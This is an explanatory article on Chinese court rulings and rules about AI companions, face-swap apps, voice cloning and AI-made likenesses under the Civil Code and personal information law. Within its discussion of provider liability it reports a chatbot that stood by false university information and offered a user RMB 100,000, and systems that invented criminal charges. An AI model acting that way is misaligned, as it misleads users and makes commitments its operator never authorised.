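# Chinese court rulings on AI companions, face-swapping and digital likeness

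## Which rights protect a person's face, name and voice in Chinese law?

Personality rights in Chinese law protect a person's name, portrait, reputation, privacy, dignity and similar interests. They took their present form in the Civil Code, which came into force on 1 January 2021, and the Personal Information Protection Law followed on 1 November that year. People have since relied on both laws against software that copies people. Some disputes concern AI companions, software characters that users talk to after choosing their name, picture and relationship to the user. Others concern face-swap templates (prepared videos into which an app's user can insert a face), cloned voices, or virtual digital humans (computer-made figures that look and act human, whether invented or modelled on a real person). China has not yet enacted a dedicated AI law, according to Global Times' *China's top court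 sets rules for AI face-swapping and voice cloning cases* (2026), so judges have decided these cases under general rules. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, told lower courts how to apply those rules to AI.

### Personality rights in the Civil Code

Article 990 of the Code lists the specific personality rights and adds that natural persons have other interests arising from personal freedom and human dignity. Lawyers call these other interests general personality rights, and they fill gaps left by the specific rights. For example, software can degrade a person in ways that go beyond misuse of their name or picture. The AI companion ruling rests partly on this clause.

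Article 1012 gives people the right to a name, which lets them choose, use and change their name and allow others to use it. Article 1014 forbids anyone else to interfere with the name, misappropriate it or impersonate its bearer. Article 1017 extends the same protection to stage names, pen names and online names that are so well known that another person's use of them would confuse the public.

Article 1018 defines a portrait broadly, as an external image of a particular natural person, in any medium, by which people can identify that person. A drawing can qualify, and the image need not show a face. The portrait right is the right to control the making, use and publication of such an image. Article 1019 forbids anyone to vilify or deface a portrait, or to forge one with information technology. The legislature added the ban on forgery during drafting in response to deepfakes. The same article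 requires the person's consent to make, use or publish the portrait, unless a statute provides otherwise. Article 1020 contains the main exceptions, including classroom teaching and unavoidable use in news reporting. The previous law, from 1986, forbade unauthorised use of a portrait only when it was for profit. The Code dropped that condition, so a free app can also infringe.

The Code covers voice much more briefly, in one sentence of Article 1023 that applies the portrait rules by reference to the protection of a natural person's voice. This means that judges carry over the consent requirement and the ban on forgery, adjust them as needed for sound, and decide for themselves when a voice is recognisable. The Code does not use the term "voice right", hence the more cautious term "voice interests".

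Personality rights end at death, but Article 994 lets the spouse, children and parents sue over harm to a dead person's name, portrait, reputation, honour, privacy or remains. Other close relatives may sue only if there is no spouse or child and the parents have also died. Article 997 lets a living person ask a court for a quick order to stop an infringement of their personality rights that is happening or about to happen. The applicant needs evidence of the infringement and must show that delay would cause harm that is hard to repair. In an ordinary lawsuit, the claimant can seek an apology and compensation. Under Article 1182, a court can base compensation for financial loss on either the claimant's loss or the infringer's gain. Article 1183 allows damages for emotional distress only in serious cases.

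Who has to pay is a separate matter. By default, under Article 1165, a person is liable for harm caused through fault. Article 1194 applies liability to internet users and service providers who themselves infringe someone's rights online. The three articles after it deal with a provider whose user did the harm:

- Under Article 1195 the injured person notifies the provider, giving preliminary evidence and their real identity. The provider must promptly forward the notice to the user and take necessary measures, such as deleting the material or blocking access to it. A provider that fails to do so shares liability with the user for the additional harm.
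- Under Article 1196 the user can reply with a declaration that there was no infringement. The provider must then lift the measures unless the claimant complains to the authorities or sues within a reasonable time.
- Under Article 1197 a provider that knew or should have known of the infringement, and did nothing, is jointly liable with the user even if nobody sent a notice.

This scheme suits a neutral technical service that only hosts or carries what others post. A content provider, which a court treats as supplying the infringing material itself, is liable for its own conduct even if nobody sent it a notice. Much of the argument in the AI companion case was about whether the app company was a neutral service or a content provider.

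### Personal information

The Civil Code has separate rules for personal information. Article 1034 protects recorded information that can identify a particular natural person, alone or together with other information, and its examples include names, telephone numbers and biometric data. Under Article 1035, anyone who processes such information must have consent, unless a law or regulation provides otherwise, and the processing must be lawful, proper and necessary. Processing includes collecting, storing, using and publishing. Article 1036 excuses reasonable processing of information that the person made public or that others lawfully made public, unless the person has expressly refused or the processing harms their major interests.

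The Personal Information Protection Law builds on these articles. Its Article 13 lists consent as the first of seven legal grounds for processing personal information, and Article 14 requires that consent to be informed, voluntary and explicit. Article 27 repeats the rule that public information may be processed within a reasonable scope, but requires consent where the processing has a major effect on the individual.

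Facial data gets stricter protection because Article 28 classes biometric data as sensitive. A company may process it only for a specific purpose, with sufficient necessity and strict safeguards. Article 29 also requires separate consent, so ticking a box to accept general terms is not enough. The Supreme People's Court had already confirmed in a 2021 judicial interpretation on facial recognition that facial information is biometric. Under Article 69, if processing harms someone, the company must prove that it was not at fault. A claimant who relies on portrait right alone does not get that advantage.

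### Who has to recognise whom

All these protections depend on identifiability, the test of whether people can link an image, voice or character to a specific natural person. The test works differently for each right.

Whether an image counts as someone's portrait depends on whether viewers can tell who it shows. National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the Beijing Internet Court's reasoning in English. The court focuses on the face but also counts distinctive body parts or highly recognisable movements if they point to a particular person. For a synthetic voice, the court asks whether the general public, or the public in the relevant field, can connect it with someone by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation style. Including the relevant field helps claimants who are known only to a particular audience. Fame is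 also useful evidence under this test, and a private person with an ordinary voice may find the test harder to meet.

The law on personal information applies when a company holds data that relate to an identifiable person, even if nobody outside the company ever sees the data.

Several of these rights can apply to a single video. In an invented example, a film studio makes a short clip about a pottery class. Chen, the potter, is on screen throughout, and Zhao, a voice actor, reads the narration. An enrolment form on the table shows the name and telephone number of a pupil, Wu. An app company downloads the clip, offers it to customers for editing and trains a speech generator on the narration. Chen has a claim under portrait right. Zhao has a claim based on voice interests if listeners can recognise Zhao's voice in the generated speech. Wu never appears, but the form contains her personal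 information. The studio owns the copyright in the clip.

A licence from the studio would settle only the copyright claim. Article 1019 expressly bars the owner of a work that contains a portrait from publishing it without the consent of the person portrayed. The Beijing Internet Court reached a similar result for voices in a voice-cloning case that National Law Review translated, holding that copyright in a recording did not include the power to license AI use of the speaker's voice. Chen also has rights beyond the portrait right. If the company replaces Chen's face before it releases the clip, viewers may no longer recognise Chen, which weakens the portrait claim, but the software will still have analysed the original face. The face-swap rulings depend on this difference between showing a recognisable face and analysing one.

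### The Beijing Internet Court and its typical cases

The Beijing Internet Court opened in September 2018 and is one of three Chinese courts that specialise in online disputes, along with those in Hangzhou and Guangzhou. It hears cases at first instance, largely by video, and the losing side can appeal to a higher court in Beijing. It decided the AI companion case and several of the leading cases on altered faces. Its April 2024 judgment on a cloned voice was China's first on an AI-generated voice, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026).

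Much of what outsiders know about these judgments comes from typical cases, which are decided cases that Chinese courts publish as guidance but not as binding precedent. The Beijing Internet Court released eight typical cases on AI on 10 September 2025. According to National Law Review, such cases educate the public and steer lower courts, but a single local court's selection may have limited authority unless the Supreme People's Court also adopts the case. The Supreme People's Court had adopted two of the eight, one on a cloned voice and one on a virtual image of a person. Guiding cases rank higher than typical cases. The Supreme People's Court selects them through a formal procedure, and lower courts are supposed to follow them in similar disputes. Courts publish typical cases as their own summaries, which omit the parties' full names and often the sum awarded.

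### The 2026 Opinions

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院) issued its Opinions on trying disputes involving AI. The Opinions have 24 articles in five parts, and the court published the text with its announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026).

They have less legal force than the publicity might suggest. A member of the court's adjudication committee, its highest decision-making body, called them a "normative document" in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an account of the drafting in the court's own newspaper, 人民法院报 (People's Court Daily). The document number, Fafa (2026) No. 10, is consistent with this, since a judicial interpretation would carry the prefix Fashi. Under guidance that the Supreme People's Court gave in 2018, judges may use a normative document in their reasoning but must base the judgment itself on a statute or a judicial interpretation. Courts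 therefore still decide a claim over a cloned voice under Article 1023 of the Civil Code. In practice, though, few lower courts will want to depart from the Supreme People's Court's position.

Sun Haoliang, a law professor, argued in *规则转译* (2026), an essay in the Legal Daily (法治日报), that the Opinions adapt existing law to new settings rather than create a separate body of rules. Most of the text fits that reading. Article 3, for instance, keeps fault as the default basis for liability and lists what judges should weigh, including how autonomous the system was, what precautions were technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

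#### Replicas, voices and the dead

Under Article 4, someone infringes the right to a person's name or portrait, or a related interest, if they use AI to process that name or portrait without consent, generate a virtual image that makes the person identifiable, and then use or publish it. Someone infringes voice interests if they use a person's voice as training material without consent and generate identifiable synthetic speech that imitates its timbre, intonation and pronunciation style. Both rules apply unless a statute provides otherwise. Making a recognisable replica behave badly or tell falsehoods also infringes the right to reputation if it lowers the public's opinion of the person copied or anyone else.

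The consent rule on images applies only when someone both generates an image and uses or publishes it, while the rule on voices mentions only generation. Summaries tend to omit this difference. Xinhua wrote in its English report that people infringe if they "create or distribute" a replica, which is looser than the Chinese text. A person who generates a stranger's likeness and keeps it on a private computer falls outside the wording of Article 4, though perhaps not outside Article 1019 of the Code, which requires consent even for making a portrait.

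The drafters added the rule on the dead late, at the adjudication committee's request, in response to public debate about "AI resurrection", according to the People's Court Daily. If someone makes or uses a dead person's virtual image without authorisation and so harms the person's name, portrait or reputation, close relatives can sue under Article 994. They must show harm to one of those interests, whereas for a living person it is enough that the image was used without consent. The text does not mention a dead person's voice by itself, and it does not cover disagreements within a family about whether to make a replica.

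#### Injunctions

Article 8 applies the injunction procedure of Article 997 to AI. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (刘, 2026), published in the China Youth Daily, reports an example from Si Yanli, deputy head of the Supreme People's Court's research office. A victim of a face-swapped sexual rumour who can show that delay would cause irreparable harm may apply to a court. The court can order the user to stop, and order the internet platform and the AI service provider to take measures that keep the harm from spreading. The power to order the provider to act matters when the person who made the fake is anonymous.

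Judges have found it hard to define "irreparable" harm. 人民法院报's *守好网络法治防线 护航数字经济行稳致远* (2026), an article on four typical cases of 16 September 2026, describes how one court approached it. Two video bloggers with more than 20 million followers between them kept urging fans to abuse a third blogger while her reputation lawsuit was under way. The court granted an injunction after considering how fast and how far the material was spreading, whether later compensation could repair the damage, and whether the order went further than necessary. The case did not involve AI, but the same considerations would apply to a deepfake.

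#### Training, output and prompts

Article 6, which covers training, follows the existing rules on public information. A developer who uses lawfully public personal information within a reasonable scope does not generally infringe, unless the person has expressly refused. The developer needs consent if the effect on the person is major. Judges assess the scope by the purpose, the kind and sensitivity of the information, and what the person could have expected when making it public. Read together, Articles 4 and 6 seem to allow a general speech model to learn from public recordings but not to produce a recognisable copy of one speaker's voice without consent. It is less clear how Article 6 fits with the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires separate consent for facial data, because Article 6 treats sensitivity as one factor among several.

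Under Article 7, courts should be cautious about holding providers liable for harmful output. When a generative system produces, on its own, content that infringes someone's reputation, privacy or another personality right, the provider is liable if it is notified and doesn't act in time, for example by stopping the system from generating the content. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the sender's real identity, as under Article 1195. When a user maliciously prompts the system into producing such content, the user is liable, and the provider becomes a co-defendant only if it ignored a notice. In these cases, the measures expected of a notified provider include blocking the prompts.

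The Opinions stretch the older law furthest here. Article 1195 concerns material that a user posted, while a generative model composes the material itself. According to the People's Court Daily, the drafting group defended the analogy by saying that the two situations are highly similar in the parties involved, the values at stake and the setting. Courts had already reached different results on false AI output. One cleared the provider in the country's first "AI hallucination" case, and another found liability where a system had invented criminal charges against someone. The adjudication committee worried about protecting companies too much, and said that courts may still apply Article 1197, which makes a provider liable without any notice if it overlooks an obvious infringement. The Opinions have no article on that point, so a claimant has to argue it from the Code.

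## Who is liable when an app lets users turn a public figure into an AI companion?

A public figure surnamed He sued a Shanghai technology company over its bookkeeping app, in which users could create AI companions and many had modelled one on the plaintiff. The Beijing Internet Court held the company liable as a content provider, even though users had supplied the plaintiff's name and photographs.

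Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, an article on the damages that generative AI providers should pay, gives the case number as (2020) Jing 0491 Min Chu 9526, where 2020 is the year the court registered the case. The court's own summaries omit the date of the judgment, but the court ruled before 11 April 2022, when the Supreme People's Court released nine typical cases on personality rights, including this one (Yu, 2022, *SPC Releases Typical Cases on Protection of Personality Rights*).

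### How the app produced a companion

Two of the court's summaries describe the software. One is in the Beijing Internet Court's *Top Ten Typical Cases in Five Categories*, which covers 2018 to 2023, and the other is in the court's September 2025 collection. The process had five steps:

1. A user created a companion by choosing its name, its profile picture and its relationship to the user, such as boyfriend, brother or mother. The user also decided what the two would call each other.
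2. Users who wanted the plaintiff as their companion uploaded photographs of him as profile pictures.
3. The company grouped these companions with a clustering algorithm, which sorts similar items together. It then suggested the character to other users with a collaborative recommendation algorithm, which typically picks items for one user from what similar users have chosen.
4. Users "trained" the character by uploading phrases, photographs and animated images that suited the plaintiff's persona. Some users helped to review the uploads, and the software screened and sorted them into a collection for that character.
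5. During a chat, the app chose items from the collection by topic and by the character's persona. It sent users stickers made from the plaintiff's portrait, along with flirtatious lines.

In both accounts the software selects stored material, and neither describes a model that learned to write like the plaintiff, so the word "trained" can mislead readers who know today's chatbots. A user who said goodnight to the companion might have received a line that another user had uploaded weeks earlier.

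### Name, portrait and general personality rights

The court found that users had combined the plaintiff's name, portrait and personality traits into one overall image and applied it to a software character. Using that image meant using his name and portrait without his consent, so the company infringed his rights to both.

The finding on general personality rights had a different basis. The court noted that users could choose any relationship with the character and any form of address, and could use uploaded material to shape its conversation. This tied the character closely to the real man and easily made users feel they were interacting with him. The court held that doing this without his consent infringed his dignity and personal freedom.

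The court needed the third finding because the specific rights cover only part of this harm. An app that sold phone wallpapers with the plaintiff's name and photograph would infringe his name and portrait rights, but this app also presented him as a stranger's boyfriend and attributed to him things he hadn't said. The Beijing Internet Court therefore applied both kinds of right.

A reputation claim would have been a poor substitute. It requires that the public think less of the claimant, and Xu argues that when AI generates falsehoods, this depends on whether users believe the falsehoods. People who pick a celebrity's name and picture for a companion presumably know that the celebrity is not writing to them. Under general personality rights, the court could address the simulated intimacy without finding that anyone was deceived.

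The ruling is somewhat vague because the court named the features that mattered in this app but did not say how many of them are necessary. A companion that used the plaintiff's name and face only to remind people of their monthly budget would still infringe his specific rights to his name and likeness, but it is less clear whether it would also offend his dignity.

### Why the company could not blame its users

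The company argued that it only provided a technical service. Users had set up the characters, uploaded the pictures and done the training. The user agreement forbade them to infringe anyone's rights, and the company had deleted the companions with the plaintiff's name and portrait after he sent a notice.

Under the Civil Code's notice rules, this would have been a strong defence for a neutral technical service, so the case depended largely on whether the company was one.

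The court held that the company was not a neutral provider. In its view, a provider stops being neutral when it builds its own values and purposes into a product's rules and algorithms, and these directly determine how the core functions work. Besides storing uploads, the app encouraged and organised users, through its design, to produce infringing material, which the company then used in its service. The court concluded that the company and its users had created the virtual character together. It added that a developer is better placed than an ordinary user to obtain permission for commercial use of someone's identity.

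That conclusion greatly weakened the other defences. Deleting the characters could limit further harm, but it could not excuse what the company itself had already done. The summaries record no separate answer on the user agreement, but the reasoning implies that a general ban on infringement counts for little when the same company recommends the infringing character to other users.

The phrase about embedded values and purposes is too broad to be a test by itself. Almost every large platform ranks and recommends material in its own commercial interest, but a video site does not become the author of a clip by promoting it. The ruling is more convincing if it rests on how the app's features worked together. The app asked users for a name, a face and a relationship, gathered and screened material to make the character convincing, and delivered that material as the character's side of a conversation.

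The court ordered the company to apologise publicly and pay RMB 203,000 for financial loss, reasonable expenses and emotional distress. The company appealed but later withdrew the appeal, so the judgment took effect and no higher court ruled on the content-provider reasoning.

### Companions whose replies a language model writes

Many newer companions run on language models, which compose each reply during the conversation. The findings on name and portrait easily apply to them, because those findings depend on the use of the plaintiff's identity and not on who wrote the lines. The finding on general personality rights should also apply, because a model that can answer anything in a celebrity's manner creates a stronger illusion of contact than a library of stickers.

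The company's liability is less straightforward. In the He case, the material existed before the app used it, so the company had a chance to check it. But a model generates its replies during the conversation, and the company cannot read every reply before the user does. Xu classes the He case as a dispute related to AI, not one about generative AI.

Still, before the first reply, a companion company decides whether users may create characters based on real people, whether to promote those characters, and what instructions the model receives about their personalities. A company that offers an unauthorised celebrity as a ready-made companion has done more than the defendant in the He case, where users started the process. The case for liability is weaker when a user asks a general chatbot to talk like the same celebrity, since the provider has not designed any part of its service around him.

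One court has already considered whether a chatbot's words count as its provider's, according to 浙江法治报 (2026), a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university and got false information about one of its campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and offered RMB 100,000 if it was wrong. Liang sued the company for RMB 9,999. The court held that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot make a binding declaration, and that the promise was not the company's declaration either. This protects companies from promises they never made, but it does not help a company much when the complaint is about a character it chose to offer.

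### Liability for design and liability after notice

The 2026 Opinions are more cautious about generative AI, since Article 7 makes a provider's liability depend on whether it has received a notice. Zhou Jiahai, head of the Supreme People's Court's research office, explained why in the state broadcaster's report *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担* (央视新闻, 2026). He said that output depends on training data, model parameters and the user's prompt. Providers cannot foresee every prompt, and there are too many outputs to check each one beforehand, but he said they can and should act once they have a notice.

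If the court had applied only a notice rule in the He case, the company might well have won, since it said it had deleted the characters after the plaintiff notified it. But Zhou's reasons do not fit that case well. The company had grouped the companions that bore the plaintiff's name and recommended them to more people. Its product worked as intended, and the company did not have to predict an unusual prompt.

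Other parts of the Opinions leave room for liability based on design. Article 2 directs judges to consider how general and specialised models differ, including how far companies can control them. The article on copyright requires liability to match a party's control and duty of care. According to the China Youth Daily, judges in copyright cases weigh the business model, each party's role in producing the content, who supplied the training data, what precautions the parties took and who profited. Nearly all of these factors would count against the company behind the bookkeeping app.

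The two approaches can coexist if courts ask what caused the infringement. On that reading, common situations would divide roughly as follows:

| Situation | Likely basis for the company's liability |
|---|---|
| A general chatbot invents a damaging claim about someone | Failure to act after a notice |
| A user manipulates a general chatbot into degrading a real person | Failure to act after a notice; the user is liable in any event |
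| A companion app offers or promotes real people as characters without their consent | The company's own conduct, with no notice needed |
| A companion app lets users name characters freely and overlooks obvious copies of a celebrity | Article 1197 of the Civil Code, if the company should have known |

The last situation is the hardest because a popular name in a database is weaker evidence of what the company should have known than an algorithm that recommends the character.

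Holding a company liable for its app's design still requires proof of fault. Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the claimant generally has to provide it. In a case like He's, the app's features are good evidence of fault. A company that builds a tool for collecting a celebrity's photographs and catchphrases will find it hard to argue that it could not foresee their use.

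A US federal court faced a similar choice in a Florida case over the companion service Character.AI. It allowed the service to be examined under product liability law where the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its output. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a briefing from the law firm Han Kun, cite the case as a sign that companies cannot always escape product claims by saying that an AI generated the content.

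#### Objections from work on generative AI

Some Chinese scholars would keep the rules for generative AI closer to those for online services. Their arguments would limit the reach of the He ruling, though they are not aimed at it. Writing about copyright, Xiong Qi (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, criticizes Chinese rules for not clearly separating supplying content from supplying a service. He concludes that generative platforms are still network service providers, and that courts should apply the rules for storage services to them by analogy. If a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing material, the platform could have to change the model's parameters.

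This is a reasonable starting point for a general platform, where the user decides what to ask for, but it is less persuasive for a product built around copies of real people. The He court's finding that the company was a content provider did not depend on software having produced the words, so a different view of machine-written text does not undo its reasoning.

In an earlier article, *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用*, Xu (2024) argued that the notice rule applies to generative AI directly, not just by analogy, because it is a basis for liability and not an exemption from it. This reading helps claimants because, if the rule grants no immunity, a company that obeys a notice can still be liable on another ground, such as its own design. Xu also thinks that a notified provider must try to prevent the same harmful content from appearing again, but only for a certain period and within limits set by the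 technology and the business model.

In a later article, Xu argues for milder remedies than those in the He case. Xu reasons that a provider usually acts negligently rather than intentionally when its system generates infringing content, and that a one-to-one chat often limits how far the content spreads. Xu therefore favors low damages, with no payment for emotional distress in most cases. Instead of apologizing, the provider could send a correction to the users who saw the content. Neither premise fits the bookkeeping app well, because the company deliberately built the features at issue and introduced the character to new users. Xu also limits the argument to harm that arises from a system's autonomy, and the app's stored phrases and stickers involved little autonomy.

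### When the user is liable

The plaintiff in the He case sued only the company. The court's view that the company and its users created the character together does not clear the users, and a later ruling shows how a user can be liable for publishing AI-made material. A Beijing court decided that later case in March, and China Daily reported it in July in *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026).

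The defendant had used AI to make videos about a livestreaming host who had died, falsely claiming that the host relied on pills and alcohol to work and had to stream for 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued over its own right to reputation, a personality right that organisations also have under the Civil Code. The court ordered the defendant to apologise and pay compensation. It held that users must check AI-generated content before they publish it, and noted that the defendant had neither labelled the videos as AI-generated nor cited sources.

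A user who posts a conversation with an unauthorised companion as though the celebrity had really said those things runs more legal risk than one who only chats privately. The user would be responsible for the post, and the app company could still be liable for offering the character.

### What the 2026 Interim Measures require of companion apps

Five government departments have since issued rules for companion services. The Interim Measures on human-like interactive AI services, issued on 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July. They apply to services offered to the public in China that imitate human personality, thinking and communication style in sustained emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants if these involve no such interaction.

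The Measures deal mainly with the effect on users. According to 段 and colleagues, a provider must disclose that the companion is an AI, and must not encourage emotional dependence or manipulate users into unreasonable decisions. It may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, so a minor could not have a celebrity "boyfriend" even with the celebrity's permission. Using data to train a human-like interaction model requires separate consent. A provider must also carry out a safety assessment when it launches such a feature, or when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

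These duties affect celebrity companions, but they do not settle whether a company may copy the celebrity. Labelling a companion as AI lets users know that the celebrity is not writing the messages, but it does not supply the consent that was missing in the He case. 段 and colleagues explain that the regulator addressed identity in a separate draft on digital virtual humans, which was open for comment until 6 May 2026. That draft would require separate consent before a company uses someone's sensitive personal information to model them, and the company would have to cancel the virtual human if the person withdrew consent. It also contains detailed rules on authorising the use of portraits and voices. The Interim Measures leave those matters to other law, including the Civil Code rights that the plaintiff in the He case relied on.

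It can also be unclear which companies the Measures cover. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, 2026) criticises the definitions and the uncertain position of the regulated companies, and proposes different duties for direct and indirect providers. A modern version of the bookkeeping app would raise both problems. Bookkeeping is an ordinary office task, but the companion inside the app offers sustained emotional interaction, and another company might supply the model that writes its replies.

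## When does an AI-altered face infringe, and which right?

The bookkeeping app in the AI companion case showed users the plaintiff's real photographs. Face-swapping software raises a different problem because it can remove a person's face from a video and still use the rest. On 20 June 2024 the Beijing Internet Court decided two such cases, both brought against the same app company. The plaintiffs, Liao and Wu, modelled traditional Chinese costume in short videos. The court rejected their portrait right claims but upheld their personal information claims.

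### How the app used Liao's and Wu's videos

According to *Face-swapping app fined for infringements* (Cao, 2024), the women sued separately in early 2023, and the court tried the cases together because their claims were similar. Members paid to unlock the app's face-swap templates.

To make a template, the company used a video of Liao and a photograph of someone else. According to the Beijing Internet Court's summary, an algorithm blended features from the photograph with some of Liao's own features and expressions, and the finished video showed the other person's face. It kept Liao's make-up, hairstyle, costume and movements, as well as the original lighting and camera cuts. Members could then put their own faces into the scene.

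The company argued that its videos came from lawful sources, though Cao reports that it gave the court no evidence of this. It also said that the faces in the templates were not the plaintiffs', and that it had not processed anyone's personal information because another company had supplied the face-swapping technology.

The court dismissed the portrait claims. The company had used the women's videos, but an ordinary viewer would take the person in the template for someone else. The elements that remained from the original, such as the costume and lighting, were not tied to one particular person. The court also found that the company had not defaced or forged the women's portraits.

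The personal information claims succeeded because the court held that making the template involved processing the women's personal information, and they had not consented. The company collected videos that contained their faces, and the software analysed those faces to replace them. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the court held the app company liable despite its use of an outside supplier because the company had decided how, and how far, the information would be processed.

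### Are the two findings consistent?

They are consistent if each right protects against a different harm. The court applied the recognition test for portrait right to the template, and the law on personal information to what the company did with the original video.

The ruling still has a weak point, because Article 1019 of the Civil Code requires consent to use a portrait as well as to publish one, and the company used footage in which Liao was clearly recognisable. The court held that the company had used her video but not her portrait. That makes sense if "use" means presenting the portrait to an audience, but the Code does not define it that way.

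If internal editing counted as use of a portrait, almost every face-swap would infringe portrait rights, however thoroughly the software disguised the result. Under the court's narrower reading, personal information law governs the editing instead, and that law has its own exceptions for public material.

### Public videos and the rule on model training

Anyone could watch the women's videos online, but the exception for public information does not apply after an express refusal. The company used the videos in paid software, although Taylor Wessing reports that they carried a clear statement that they were not licensed to any such software.

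Article 6 of the 2026 Opinions applies a similar rule to training AI models on public personal information. Liao would probably still win under it. The company was editing particular videos to sell as templates, which is hard to describe as training a model, and she had already refused commercial use by paid software.

The case is harder when a blogger posts similar videos without any such statement. If a developer trains a general video model on millions of videos that include the blogger's, Article 6 favours the developer unless the effect on the blogger is major. A template company would have a weaker argument, because under the Opinions the blogger's reasonable expectations count. Someone who posts costume videos expects people to watch and share them, but is unlikely to expect a company to sell the scenes with the face replaced.

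It is also unclear how specific a refusal must be. A statement about paid software may not apply to a developer who trains a free model, so a blogger who wants to prevent both would be wise to mention both.

The training rule may leave people unprotected against faces that a trained AI model later generates. In a current dispute, a model known as Qihai sued after finding a villain who looked like her in an AI-generated drama. Beijing Daily's *AI短剧何以“一张脸演百剧”？* (2026), an investigation of the industry, reports that she later saw similar faces, down to the moles, in advertisements for other dramas. She suspects, but has not proved, that the first producer trained an AI model on her photographs, so that strangers can now generate her face with a prompt as general as "model with a mole". If she is right, she could challenge the training under Article 6, but whether viewers can recognise her in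 each new face would be a separate question.

### How much the women received

Cao reports that the company had to pay 3,500 yuan (about $482). This was compensation, although Cao calls it a "fine". Of the total, 2,500 yuan was for financial loss and 1,000 yuan for emotional distress. The report says the 2,500 yuan covered the losses "of the two women", which suggests that 3,500 yuan was the total for both, or 1,750 yuan each if they shared it equally. This is not certain, because the court issued two judgments and its summary of Liao's case gives no figure.

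The company also had to apologise and stop the infringement. Neither side appealed in Liao's case, so that judgment is final.

### When viewers can still recognise the person

An earlier case from Chongqing had the opposite result on portrait right. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) summarises the case, *Peng v Chongqing XX Technology*, which ended in a final judgment on 19 May 2023. The company's software let paying members make face-swapped works with other people's faces, and the company had added Peng's portrait to the selection without his consent. Peng asked for an apology and more than 50,000 yuan, and the court ordered an apology and 3,000 yuan.

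Both companies sold face-swapping to members and used someone's image without permission. The Chongqing company included Peng's face in what it offered, whereas the Beijing company had replaced Liao's face before members saw the template. The Chongqing court also considered the argument that an app is no longer in the app stores. A judge can consider whether people can still get the software elsewhere, whether the company still updates it, and who collects the fees.

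A portrait can be recognisable without being realistic. In *Cheng v. Sun*, another of the Beijing Internet Court's typical cases, both parties belonged to a WeChat group for photographers. Sun used AI software to turn Cheng's profile photograph into an anime-style picture of Cheng in revealing clothes, and posted it to the group. The court found that members could recognise Cheng from the face shape, pose and styling, and the conversation around the picture. It held that Sun had infringed Cheng's portrait right, and also the right to reputation, because the picture had prompted crude discussion in the group.

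Cheng repeatedly told Sun to stop, but Sun sent Cheng more pictures privately, including figures with wooden legs or three arms and exposed breasts. Nobody else in the group had seen these pictures, so they could hardly have changed anyone's opinion of Cheng. The court held that the pictures humiliated Cheng and so infringed general personality rights. It ordered a public apology and damages for emotional distress, and neither side appealed.

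The context of a picture can matter even more than it did for Cheng. In a case without AI, a company that advertised domestic helpers published an article with nine close-ups of a famous hurdler, one of his face and the others of parts of his body, including an ear, a hand and his feet. The Beijing Internet Court accepted that most people could not identify someone from such close-ups alone. But the text mentioned his Olympic victory in 2004 and his world record of 12.88 seconds, which left little doubt about who he was. The company argued that the article praised him, but the court replied that praise is not a statutory exception and awarded him an apology and 5,000 yuan.

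This reasoning limits how far a face-swap company can rely on Liao's case. The template still showed her body and movements, but without her face they did not identify her to the general public. If the company had put her name in the template's title, the text could have linked the template to her, as it did for the hurdler. The choice of audience also matters. The court asked what ordinary viewers would see, but in Cheng's case it asked what the members of one chat group could recognise. Liao's regular followers might have recognised her series at once.

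### A copyright claim for what the software keeps

The court in Liao's case said anyone whose creative work the company had taken could make their own claim. Sun Mingxi, one of the judges, said in *Beijing court rules 'face-swapping' app infringed on personal information* (Global Times, 2024) that the company had profited from other people's labour by using the make-up, costumes and lighting.

In Shanghai, a video maker named Chen won a copyright claim against a company whose face-swapping mini-program offered users 13 short historical costume videos that Chen had filmed. The Jiading court held that the videos with replaced faces still infringed because their scenes and movements remained substantially similar to the originals. It rejected the company's arguments that this was fair use and that its technology was neutral, noting that the company earned money from advertising and memberships.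 China Justice Observer's *SPC's 2024 Typical IP Cases Include AI Face-Swap Ruling* (2025) puts the award at 7,500 yuan, less than 600 yuan per video.

The scenery and movements were therefore central to Chen's copyright claim, although they could not establish Liao's portrait claim. Someone who films and appears in a video may have both copyright and personal information claims. Copyright is a less certain remedy against training a model on the videos. Li Jian, who heads the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property division, told China Youth Daily that views were sharply divided on unlicensed training with copyrighted works, so the Opinions leave the question open.

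### AI short dramas and the coincidence defence

Face-swapping has since spread to short dramas, which are stories told in many brief episodes and watched mostly on phones. China's market for them passed 100 billion yuan in 2025 (Chen, 2026, *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes*). AI lets producers make them without hiring actors, and some of the AI characters look like famous people.

In March 2026 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for an actress whose likeness had appeared in two segments of a 44-episode drama. Legal Daily's *AI “盗脸”，不能只靠事后追责* (2026) identifies her as Dilraba Dilmurat. She had sued the production company and the company that showed the drama on its platform.

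The production company said that the resemblance to the actress was a coincidence. It argued that it had entered no prompts about her, that some generated faces were statistically bound to resemble someone, and that it had quickly removed the material when she complained. But *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute* (Cao, 2026) reports that the company could not reproduce its AI process for the court because of technical problems. The court found the company's account unsupported. Many viewers had named the actress in their comments, which was important evidence that she was recognisable.

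The platform cited its licence to distribute the drama as a defence. The court held that such a licence does not cover the portrait rights of people who appear in the drama, and that the platform should have reviewed the material. Both companies had to apologise publicly and compensate her for financial loss. Reports of the case do not include the sum.

The ruling does not settle what happens when a resemblance really is accidental. The company's claim failed for lack of evidence, so a producer with complete records of its prompts and reference images might do better. The face would be just as recognisable, but the records could help the producer show that it was not at fault.

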